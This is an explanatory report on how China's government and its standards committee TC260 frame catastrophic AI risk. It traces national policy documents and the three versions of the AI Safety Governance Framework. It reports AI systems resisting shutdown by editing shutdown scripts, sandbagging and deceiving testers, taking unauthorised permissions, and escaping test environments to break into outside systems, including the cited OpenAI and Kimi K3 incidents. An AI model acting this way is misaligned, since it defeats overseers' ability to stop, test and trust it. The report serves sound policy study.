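# How the Chinese government frames catastrophic AI risk, and where its standards committee TC260 fits

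## What is TC260, and where does it stand in China's government?

TC260 is the Chinese committee that drafts most of the country's technical standards on cybersecurity, data protection and the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Its full name is the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity. It dates from 15 April 2002, according to the *Cyber Policy Portal Database* of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, which still lists it under its older name, the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee. By April 2026 TC260 had published over 400 national standards and had more than 80 others in progress, according to *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) by the Seconded European Standardization Expert in China (SESEC), who follows Chinese standards for European industry.

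Among people who study AI risk, TC260 is better known for its AI Safety Governance Framework than for its standards. The committee first issued the Framework, which is not itself a standard, in September 2024 and revised it in September 2025 and September 2026. It lists the dangers of AI, including weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control over AI, alongside suggested safeguards. How much the inclusion of these two dangers means depends on what TC260 is and what force its documents have.

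### Members and parent bodies

A national technical committee in China is a technical organisation that plans, drafts and reviews standards for a single field, according to *如何申报国家级 TC 委员*, the Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation's guide for prospective members. It is neither a ministry nor a legal person. It must have at least 25 members, representing producers, operators, users, consumers and the public interest. Members hold jobs elsewhere, and their employers must recommend them.

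TC260's formal parent is the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), which approves such committees. The State Council, China's cabinet, has authorised the SAC and the State Administration for Market Regulation to manage national standards. However, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and AI, steers TC260's work. SESEC's *Who is who in the Chinese standardization* lists guidance of TC260 among the CAC's duties. An agenda from SESEC (2026) for TC260's spring 2026 meetings names Wang Jingtao as both deputy director of the CAC and chairman of TC260.

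Descriptions of the committee differ because on paper it belongs to the SAC, the national standards body, but in practice the CAC has the larger say in its AI work. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, places TC260 under the CAC. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that resemble foreign AI safety institutes, places it within the SAC.

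The CAC also carries out the work of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace that Xi Jinping chairs, according to the US-China Business Council's *Cyberspace Administration of China/ Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission* (2021). A chain of authority therefore runs from Xi's commission through the CAC to the chairman of TC260. This gives the committee's documents some political weight, but TC260 is not a regulator and cannot fine a company or order a model off the market. The newsletter Geopolitechs, in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, argues that the arrangement suits the CAC, which has been in no hurry to write new binding law since its rules on generative AI and maintains its influence through TC260's yearly Framework.

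Government officials have long held TC260's senior posts. USITO's *TC260 New Committee Opened To Foreign Participation* describes an earlier committee of 81 members, with vice-chairmen from agencies including the CAC, the industry and public security ministries, and the State Secrecy Bureau. Four foreign companies had just become full members. The secretariat was at the China Electronics Standardization Institute, as it is now.

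Until 2026, a TC260 group on emerging technologies handled most of the committee's AI work, along with quantum computing. In March 2026 the committee set up a separate group for AI, Working Group 9. *AI Safety in China #26*, from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, reports that the group's chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. It lists vice-chairs from the national computer emergency response team (CNCERT), an industry ministry think tank, a police research institute and a state security evaluation centre. The group began with 89 member organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 200 organisations sent people to the group's second plenary meeting in May to discuss 16 proposed standards.

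At the first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The priorities TC260 published a few days later are more routine. They cover the grading of AI applications, tests of the maturity of companies' safety practices, humanlike chat services, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user), guardrails and personal data. Weapons and loss of control do not have their own headings, although work on agents could touch on loss of control.

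### Which texts bind whom

Ng (2024), in *AI Policy in China*, a talk based on Concordia AI's research, sorts Chinese AI policy into layers, from binding regulations down to voluntary standards. The table extends this ranking to the other kinds of text relevant to this report. The last row is a diplomatic initiative, which is addressed to foreign governments and has no rank among domestic rules.

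| Kind of text | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party decision | Central Committee of the Communist Party | Party and state officials, who must turn it into policy | Third Plenum decision, July 2024 |
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Everyone within the law's scope | Cybersecurity Law |
| Ministry regulation | The CAC or other ministries, often jointly | Companies and people in the activity it covers | Interim rules on generative AI, July 2023 |
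| Mandatory standard (GB) | SAC, on a ministry's proposal | Companies whose products or services it covers | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI content |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | SAC | Nobody by its own force | GB/T 45654-2025, on generative AI services |
| Technical guidance | TC260, in its own name | Nobody | AI Safety Governance Framework |
| Diplomatic initiative | Chinese government | Nobody; it sets out a position for other states | Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 |

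A Party decision has the most authority of any of these, but it directs officials and does not bind companies as a law does. The Third Plenum decision, for example, called for a system to supervise AI safety, and within a few weeks this had become a task for standards writers. The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, told the state news agency Xinhua that China would develop standards for safety testing and emergency response, in an interview summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*.

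China has no general AI law, only drafts by legal scholars. Legislators have added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, but it is in a chapter on what the state will support, and Concordia AI judges in *AI Safety in China #23* that it creates no new duties for developers. Most of the binding rules on AI are ministry regulations, such as the interim rules on generative AI that the CAC and six other departments issued in 2023.

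Standards rank below these. GB stands for *guobiao*, "national standard", and the T in GB/T marks a standard as recommended. TC260 can also publish technical documents under its own name. *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety* (Geopolitechs, 2024) describes these as preparatory material for a national standard, or as a stopgap where none exists. The Framework is one of these technical documents, according to the CAC's notice on its second version.

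A voluntary text can still matter a good deal in practice. Regulation requires providers of generative AI services to register with the authorities and assess their own safety, and Ng reports that in 2024 those assessments largely followed a TC260 technical document. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, expects something similar of the newest Framework. In a television interview that the news site 华侨网 reprinted as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen said that the document is not compulsory but gives regulators a ruler to measure companies against. This is one scholar's expectation, and it depends on regulators using the Framework that way.

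Xinhua's release notice for the third version of the Framework, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), presents the first two versions as a way of carrying out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic statement addressed to the world. This link helps explain the Framework's purpose but adds nothing to its legal force, because the Initiative has none.

### How labelling became an obligation

TC260's guidance can become mandatory, and the clearest completed example is the labelling of AI-generated content. It began with a voluntary watermarking standard in 2023. A 2024 draft called for online platforms, as well as the makers of AI tools, to control the spread of synthetic content, for instance with warning labels. In January 2025 TC260 published a draft plan of all the standards it thought necessary to implement the first Framework. Sheehan and Singer trace the labelling standards to that plan,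 though work on labelling had started before the Framework existed.

The result was GB 45438-2025, a mandatory standard that took effect on 1 September 2025, as the compliance firm Tech Jack Solutions notes. A CAC regulation requiring content to carry labels came into force the same day, and the standard gives the technical method for labelling.

TC260 writes the text of standards but cannot make them mandatory on its own. Ministries propose mandatory standards, and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) decides whether a proposal qualifies as one. TC260 also writes guidance for standards that are mandatory. In July 2026, it released three draft guides to help companies comply with a mandatory standard on wiping data from electronic products (USITO, 2026).

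Much of TC260's work stops a step short of this. In February 2024 the committee issued a technical document on the safety of generative AI services. It advised providers to watch for long-term risks, including models that copy or modify themselves, deceive, or help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, but set no concrete tests for them. When TC260 turned the document into a draft national standard that May, it removed the passage on long-term risks. It also dropped a rule, which the industry had opposed, that services could build only on foundation models registered with the authorities. The final version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect in November 2025 as a recommended standard. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found that China's first national standards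 on AI security, including this one, covered current harms but not emerging frontier risks.

Working Group 9 is preparing a mandatory standard for AI agents, which the CAC proposed. China Mobile, a state-owned operator, is leading the drafting. The proposal calls for human intervention in high-risk operations and for an emergency shutdown. Some participants object that there is no settled definition of an agent and that binding rules this early could hold back innovation. If the final standard keeps these provisions, it would make one kind of safeguard against losing control of an AI system legally binding, at least for agents on phones, computers and cloud services.

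### The word *anquan*

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". English speakers tend to use safety for protection against accidents and a system's own faults, and security for protection against attackers. Translators have to choose between them, and their choices differ. TC260's own English title for its framework is *AI Safety Governance Framework*, but DataGuidance's *China* (2024) calls the first version a "safety" framework in its headline and a "Security" framework in the text. SESEC calls Working Group 9 the AI Security group, while Concordia AI calls it the AI Safety group. The newsletter ChinAI uses "Safety/Security".

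The ambiguity makes it harder to identify references to catastrophic risk in these documents. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) uses *anquan* for false answers from a chatbot, poisoned training data, foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips, and AI that escapes human control. An official promise to strengthen "AI safety" could refer to any of these, and readers can tell which only from the surrounding text.

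### Catastrophic risk and content control

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale. Discussion of it focuses mainly on two examples. The first is that a malicious person could use an AI system for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons that would otherwise be too difficult for them to get or use. The second is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, and which can happen without a malicious user.

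Frontier risk is risk from the most capable general-purpose models. The term refers to the source of the harm, whereas catastrophic risk refers to its size. The two often overlap, because the most capable models are the most likely to help with a weapon or to evade their operators. But a specialised biology model could cause a catastrophe without being a frontier model, and frontier models can do a lot of damage that is far from catastrophic.

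Sheehan and Singer identify control over politically sensitive content as the main driver of most of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents, found that the draft standard on generative AI also dealt mainly with output the Party finds objectionable, including pornography, hate speech and criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. To test whether a model avoids such output, a provider must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, according to Tech Jack Solutions. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of 300, and may wrongly refuse no more than 5 per cent of legitimate questions.

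Ng sees a possible link between the two concerns. The registry and the self-assessments already exist, so a regulator worried about biological weapons could add that subject to what developers must check. This is plausible for weapons, because a model can refuse a question about making a pathogen. It is less convincing for loss of control, because testing a model with a bank of forbidden questions reveals little about whether an agent would resist being switched off.

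TC260 writes about catastrophic AI risk, the CAC guides it, and some of its texts become binding, but this doesn't show that it is China's authority on the subject. Drafting safeguards is a narrower job than being responsible for the risk. The Party and the government set the aims, and TC260 supplies technical detail. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* lists TC260 for its standards work, and institutions such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory for research and evaluations. Finding out whether any official text also puts the committee in charge of catastrophic risk requires checking the texts themselves, starting with the national policy documents that direct its work.

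## How do China's national policy documents describe catastrophic AI risk?

Between 2023 and 2025 China issued three documents that guide its work on AI safety: a diplomatic initiative, a Communist Party decision and an international action plan. All three treat AI as a source of risk, but none describes a catastrophe in detail or links AI to CBRN weapons. The language became more explicit in 2026, when Xi Jinping spoke publicly about loss of control and a writer in the Party's main theory journal raised the possibility that AI could threaten human survival.

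### The Global AI Governance Initiative

The Global AI Governance Initiative was aimed mainly at a foreign audience from the start. Xi announced it on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). Five days later, China's ambassador to the UN asked the Secretary-General to circulate the text as a General Assembly document (Zhang, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

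The passage closest to catastrophic risk is in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which says developers should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The clause is part of a sentence about research that also asks developers to make AI more explainable and their data more accurate. The *Initiative* doesn't explain how people might lose control. The clause could refer to runaway AI, but it could equally mean only that a person should be able to overrule a faulty program.

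The Initiative urges countries to act together against misuse of AI by "terrorists, extreme forces, and transnational organized criminal groups". It doesn't specify the kinds of misuse, which could include help with a biological weapon, propaganda, or fraud. It separately asks all countries, especially the major ones, to be "prudent and responsible" with military AI.

The Initiative also proposes a system for testing AI "based on AI risk levels", together with "tiered and category-based management", which means stricter treatment for more dangerous kinds of AI. It does not define the levels or assign testing to any agency.

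Much of the Initiative concerns access to AI rather than danger from it. China opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and objects to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China a year earlier, so foreign readers would have known whom China meant. China also calls for a greater voice for developing countries and supports discussion of an international AI institution under the UN.

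SESEC reports that at TC260's standards week in early November 2023, Gao Lin, who directed the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, proposed using the Initiative as a guiding framework for writing standards. This gave TC260 a political cue to address human control and misuse, but the Initiative did not describe either risk in a way that TC260 could turn into a test.

### The Third Plenum decision

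In July 2024, the Party's Central Committee adopted the Third Plenum decision, a reform programme for the whole country. The part on national security includes half a sentence on AI safety.

That half-sentence comes at the end of an article on public safety. The article first covers emergency command, natural disasters, industrial accidents, food and medicines, and the need for better monitoring and early warning in biosecurity. Its last sentence is an instruction to officials to strengthen the cybersecurity system and establish an AI safety supervision system (人工智能安全监管制度).

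Some foreign commentators see the placement as important. An opinion piece from RealClearWire (2025) argues for a US-China deal against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It notes that Chinese academics have warned of existential risk, then immediately cites the listing of AI beside biohazards and natural disasters. The placement suggests that the Central Committee regards AI as a possible cause of public emergencies. But the same article also covers food safety and factory accidents, so the list does not show how large an emergency the drafters had in mind. The decision does not mention loss of control or misuse of AI, or explain what the supervision system should test.

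Generative AI appears separately, in the part on culture, where the Central Committee calls for better mechanisms to develop and manage it, among measures on internet governance, online news and public opinion. The Central Committee's other entry for AI is next to hazards that injure and kill people. This suggests that the leadership sees AI safety as more than control over what chatbots write, which the passage on culture would have covered.

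Neither passage mentions TC260, the CAC or any other agency, and neither calls for a new body. The decision therefore leaves open who should build the supervision system.

### The Global AI Governance Action Plan

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) came out on 26 July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, where the Chinese government also holds a high-level meeting on AI governance. Its thirteen points call on governments, companies, research institutions and international organisations to act. The first five points deal with development, covering innovation, the use of AI in industry, computing infrastructure and open-source software, while safety is the tenth point.

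Point 10 of the Action Plan is more practical than anything in the Initiative. It calls for timely risk assessment, "categorized and tiered management approaches" and a system for testing AI. It also calls for countries to share information about threats and develop emergency responses, and covers data security, research into making AI more interpretable, and ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse. One stated aim is a "widely recognized safety governance framework". TC260 had published a document with nearly that name ten months earlier, but the Action Plan does not mention it.

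Point 8 also doesn't mention the committee, even though it covers standards. It supports dialogue among national standards bodies and names three international ones, including the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The point gives industry a prominent role in speeding up standards on security and ethics.

In some respects the Action Plan is weaker on catastrophic risk than the Initiative. It omits the Initiative's clause on keeping AI under human control, leaving only the general word "controllability". It also drops the references to terrorists, criminal groups and military AI, and does not mention CBRN weapons or loss of control. A government could carry out every measure in point 10 without testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The procedures would still be useful to a government that wanted to run such tests, because addressing any danger requires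 some means of assessment and emergency response.

### Sharper language in 2026

Xi addressed the World AI Conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026. In his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he made four "observations", the first on innovation and the second on risk. Under the second, he called for laws, technical monitoring and "early warning and emergency response systems", and for AI to be "always under human control". Near the end, he said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

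This was Xi's first known reference to loss of control of AI in particular, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' comments. He had given a similar warning about future technologies in general at a Politburo study session in January. Arcesati notes that "controllable" (可控) is an old word in Chinese AI policy that can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Loss of control" (失控) is narrower and probably means AI systems misbehaving. She also notes that Xi separated "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which may indicate concern about flaws in the models themselves as well as about how people use them.

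Even so, Arcesati doubts that Xi's speech shows concern about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The day before the speech, an essay in the Party's theory journal had described human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. In September 2024, before Xi's speech, TC260's first Framework had already described AI competing with humans for control.

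A week after the speech, the website of that journal, Qiushi ("Seeking Truth"), published a commentary by Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) titled *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (roughly, "Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"). It describes how two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well they could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had relaxed their safety restrictions for the test but barred them from direct internet access. The models broke out of the test environment, reached the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and found a way into its servers. The commentary compares them to a student who leaves the exam hall to search the teacher's desk for the answers.

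Zhong Yan takes the wider danger seriously. The piece explains the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips, and quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI escapes control completely. It also cites Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who disagrees and argues that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong Yan concludes that more and more people regard the risk as real.

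Zhong Yan then blames American policy, arguing that it leaves AI to the market and pays little attention to safety, and cites the break-in as proof. European policy, Zhong Yan says, errs the other way and holds back innovation. The commentary's remedy is to govern AI faster while continuing to develop it, and "by no means" to refuse it. This diagnosis is incomplete, because models made under Chinese policy can also get past test controls. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) recounts that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the controls of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute.

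The journal itself published the most alarming statement on 16 November, in Qing Yuan's (青原, 2026) *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical difficulties of governing AI globally. After discussing forged recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and military AI that could escalate a conflict by mistake, Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan also warns that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival.

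Matt Sheehan, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post (jacquesthibs, 2026). The post also reports reasons for caution. Readers may take the essay as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy, and it does not call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers also understand the key phrase loosely as a burst of intelligence, rather than the runaway self-improvement that "intelligence explosion" suggests in English.

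The rest of the essay supports the cautious reading. Qing Yuan devotes one sentence to the warning, then turns to the gap between rich and poor countries, citing World Bank figures that a few developed countries have 87 per cent of large models and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital. The essay proposes "red lines" that nobody may cross, but it does not define them or assign an agency to watch for the danger it describes. It also calls for room for industry to experiment, and suggests that countries begin cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as weather warnings and disaster relief.

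Eleven days later, the journal's website republished the essay's remedies in Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), without the sentence on human survival. The omission is weak evidence of second thoughts, because the editors left out the whole first part of the essay, which contained the sentence, and linked to the full version.

Sheehan's point and the cautious reading are compatible. Officials read Qiushi for the Party's current thinking, so the sentence's appearance there shows that the subject is acceptable at a high level. But essays in Qiushi are not orders, and this one proposes no policy in response to a threat to human survival.

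### The September rebuke

Between the speech and the essay, China's Foreign Ministry dismissed American warnings about AI. On the weekend of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow frontier work, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI made similar appeals. The ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

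Guo's answer does not necessarily conflict with what Xi said about loss of control two months earlier, because the question was about an essay in which Amodei argued for more than caution. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a "grave danger" to the world and urged the United States to keep restricting chip sales to China, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). Any Chinese spokesperson would have objected to that, whatever the government thinks about runaway AI. The ministry's tone was milder on 26 September, when it said that it "attaches importance" to President Trump's use of the term "super intelligence", according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

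An essay by the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, is better evidence of what worries Chinese officials. Published in the CAC's journal on 13 September, it lists six major AI risks, the first being a threat to "our political security, institutional security, and ideological security" (translated by Martin, 2026, in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen also names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a leap in hacking ability that could endanger China's infrastructure. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (Thorbecke, 2026), a column in The Straits Times, notes that he does not mention human extinction. A security minister has professional reasons to put political threats first, but loss of control would also have been a natural subject for him.

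### How sincere is the language?

China may talk about catastrophic risk mainly for diplomatic advantage. The Initiative, the Action Plan and Xi's speech all had foreign audiences and combined safety with offers to developing countries. In the speech, Xi promised 5,000 training places and celebrated the new World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has set up in Shanghai. He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint Chinese writers make about American export controls.

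China also has a motive for addressing these risks. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, argues that China cannot lead on AI governance without engaging with dangers that worry other countries. In 2025, more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state called for binding limits on AI, and China has reason to show such people that it shares their concern. Lu sees a real shift in China's posture but leaves open whether it is "strategic or opportunistic".

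The lack of any demanding commitment supports the same conclusion. None of these texts asks a Chinese developer to delay a model or sets a capability level at which work must stop. jacquesthibs notes that Chinese laboratories talk openly about AI that improves itself, which could lead to an intelligence explosion. One of them, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

The case that Chinese authorities are really concerned relies on texts written for a Chinese audience, which are less likely to be explained by diplomacy. The Third Plenum decision, which directs China's own officials, put AI safety alongside biosecurity. In January, Xi raised loss of control with the Politburo, at a type of meeting that outsiders can read about only in summaries. In May 2026, the CAC and other departments issued guidelines on AI agents that list "operational loss of control" as a security risk.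 According to AsiaOne, the guidelines require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. This evidence suggests that Chinese authorities take the risk of AI escaping human oversight seriously enough to plan for it.

Lu's account also suggests that concern might have grown because Chinese models are now close to the frontier. While they lagged behind American ones, officials could more easily treat the safety of the most capable models as a distant problem. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

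The leaders may also sincerely want AI kept under control but care most about staying in control themselves. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, argues that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. This reading fits Chen's ranking of the risks well, but it fits the agent guidelines less easily, because an agent that ignores its user is a problem for any government.

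China's failure to call for a slowdown is fairly weak evidence that its concern about catastrophic risk is insincere, because a government that believes in the danger may still refuse to stop if it thinks its rival will carry on. Many American officials and companies are in the same position. The lack of thresholds and designated agencies is stronger evidence, since China could define a dangerous capability or choose a body to test for it without losing any advantage to the United States.

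The evidence suggests real concern about AI systems that act outside their operators' control, particularly agents and models with hacking skills. There is much less evidence of concern about human extinction, and what there is in these national-level texts comes largely from one sentence by Qing Yuan. Foreign governments may soon have more evidence. On 20 November 2026, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

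## How do TC260's frameworks turn national policy into risks and safeguards?

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, released on 9 September 2024, states in its opening paragraph that its purpose is to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative and build consensus on AI safety among governments, companies and other organisations.

Several of the Initiative's positions reappear almost unchanged in TC260's framework, including risk-based testing, objections to measures that disrupt the AI supply chain, and support for an international AI institution under the UN. TC260 added detail by turning the Initiative's brief references to human control and terrorist misuse into entries in a list of risks, and a table at the end pairs each entry with countermeasures. It also proposed registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" pass a threshold, which comes close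 to a rule for frontier models, but it gave no figure.

The Party's Third Plenum decision called for an AI safety supervision system seven weeks before the first Framework appeared, and probably gave more weight to work that TC260 had already begun. Seven weeks is a short time to draft such a document from nothing, and TC260 cites only the Initiative. The Framework's contents would still fit the Party's call, since a supervision system would need testing, registration and emergency plans. The decision's influence is easier to see in a revised national emergency plan of February 2025, which lists AI safety beside animal epidemics and financial anomalies as a risk to monitor. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* connects this plan to the decision.

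### Weapons

In Framework 1.0, TC260 warned that AI could greatly lower the skill that non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, but it did not list radiological weapons. TC260 proposed three safeguards. Before training, developers should exclude sensitive data on these weapons. When they offer a service, they should limit what it does and remove features that people could abuse. Once the system is in use, they should be able to trace what people use it for.

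Excluding sensitive data is difficult because much of what a person would need to know to grow a dangerous pathogen is ordinary microbiology, and removing all of it would make a model much less useful. TC260 did not define "sensitive data" or propose a way to test whether excluding it had worked.

Framework 2.0 (September 2025) describes the danger more fully. It warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to these weapons, and says that extremists could obtain the knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. Sheehan and Singer say this may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model inevitably gives it knowledge with both civilian and military uses.

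The remedy changed less than the concern. Sheehan and Singer cite excluding sensitive training data as one of the countermeasures in 2.0, but 1.0 already included it in nearly the same words. It is also poorly suited to the new concern, because a model that can search outside documents may find what its developer left out of the training data.

In the principles of Framework 3.0 (September 2026), TC260 calls for active study of consensus norms for dealing with "catastrophic risk" (灾难性风险). The same sentence makes innovation the first priority. The call is a commitment to research, and the norms could concern weapons, loss of control or both.

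The preface and principles of 3.0 do not name CBRN weapons. The preface gives more attention to automated cyberattacks, which TC260 says are reshaping the balance between attackers and defenders. In 1.0, cyber weapons shared an entry with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In 3.0, cybersecurity threats have their own category, which includes agents that launch attacks nobody asked for while pursuing a legitimate task.

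### Loss of control

TC260 listed loss of control last among the risks in version 1.0, under the heading of ethics. It said that AI might "in the future" acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and attempt "to seize control from humans". China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) highlighted this passage when the framework appeared.

The safeguard against loss of control was much more modest than the danger. The table in 1.0 lists only one technical measure, efficient emergency controls for AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors. TC260 prescribed the same measure for AI's disruption of the "traditional social order", including changing views on employment and fertility. Elsewhere it advised users in key sectors to keep AI under human control and be ready to switch to manual methods. These measures would do little about a model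 that misbehaved in its developer's laboratory.

To guard against loss of control, Framework 2.0 calls for humans to keep the final say at critical stages and suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations". A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when its behaviour crosses a set limit, while one-click control lets a person stop it. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology whom Sheehan and Singer quote, wrote that 2.0 had brought existential risks "into policy considerations". This slightly overstates the change, since the first version already included both weapons and loss of control, but 2.0 gave more serious attention to safeguards.

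TC260 made its biggest change in 3.0, when it began listing some of the behaviour behind loss of control among the technical faults of models, in the same group as false answers. A model may break rules to complete a task, take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive the people testing it, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. The Framework still lists the broader possibility of AI escaping human control as a risk to society.

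A box in 3.0 gives examples, which TC260 attributes to industry reports without naming the models:

- Some models refused to stop after a user told them to shut down, and edited or disabled the shutdown script so that they could continue working.
- Some noticed that they were being tested, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done in order to get a better evaluation.
- Others exploited flaws in a test environment to escape it and break into real systems outside, in pursuit of a higher score. This closely resembles the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face.

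TC260 concludes that such behaviour casts doubt on whether people can control and interrupt AI, and whether safety tests are valid. This is also a problem for the safeguards in 2.0. A circuit breaker works only if the model cannot disable it, so developers would have to keep it out of the model's reach. Good test results could also be misleading if the model was hiding something.

Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to draft version 3.0, told the state broadcaster CCTV that the new version combines companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. More testers would catch a careless or dishonest company, but they might miss a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, because it could fool each of them in the same way.

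In the preface to 3.0, TC260 goes further and writes that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress, as models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control, but the preface proposes no limit on self-improvement. The idea appeared in this technical document two months before the essay on an "intelligence explosion" in Qiushi, the Party's main theory journal.

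### Open-weight models

An open-weight model lets anyone download and modify its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Chinese documents usually call such models open-source. Open-weight models are awkward for TC260 because Chinese companies release many of them and the government generally supports this.

In version 1.0 of its framework, TC260 addressed the risks of open-source models only indirectly, noting that flaws in a foundation model can pass to products that other developers build on it. It also recommended open-source releases as a way to make China's AI supply chain more secure. In version 2.0, it warned that open-source models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights, but they find the proposed remedy, better assessment of how flaws spread,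 "unsatisfying".

Framework 3.0 explains the technical problem more clearly. Users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and its developer cannot repair every copy. TC260 then balances this with the faults of closed models, whose rules are opaque, hard for outsiders to audit and impossible for users to adjust. In an exchange with the law scholar Wen Yuheng, reprinted by 华侨网, a television interviewer said that 3.0 also sets red lines for people who download and use open-source models. Such rules may influence companies, but a terrorist group would ignore them.

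Open weights weaken most of the safeguards that TC260 proposes against the other two dangers. A developer cannot trace how a model is used on someone else's computer or press a button to stop it. Excluding data from training is less affected, because a downloaded model still lacks whatever its developer left out, although a determined user could train it further on the missing material.

### Grading the risk

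Framework 2.0 introduced a system for grading AI products by three factors: how intelligent the system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. Wen says in the 华侨网 interview that the purpose is to identify where safety requirements should rise because the risk is higher, and where they can be relaxed because it is lower. Sheehan and Singer describe the grading system as high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and note that TC260 wants regulators in each sector to adapt it. Framework 3.0 keeps the three factors and has an appendix on the principles of grading.

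The three factors suit ordinary products fairly well. Under them, a simple chatbot with a hundred million users and a capable agent in a power station would both deserve attention, for different reasons. The factors suit frontier risk less well, because two of them concern how people use a system after release. A powerful new model that only its developer is testing has a narrow use and very few users, but the Hugging Face break-in happened at that stage. The grading system could rank such a model too low unless a high level of intelligence is enough by itself to put it in the top grade.

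### Xi's words in the Framework

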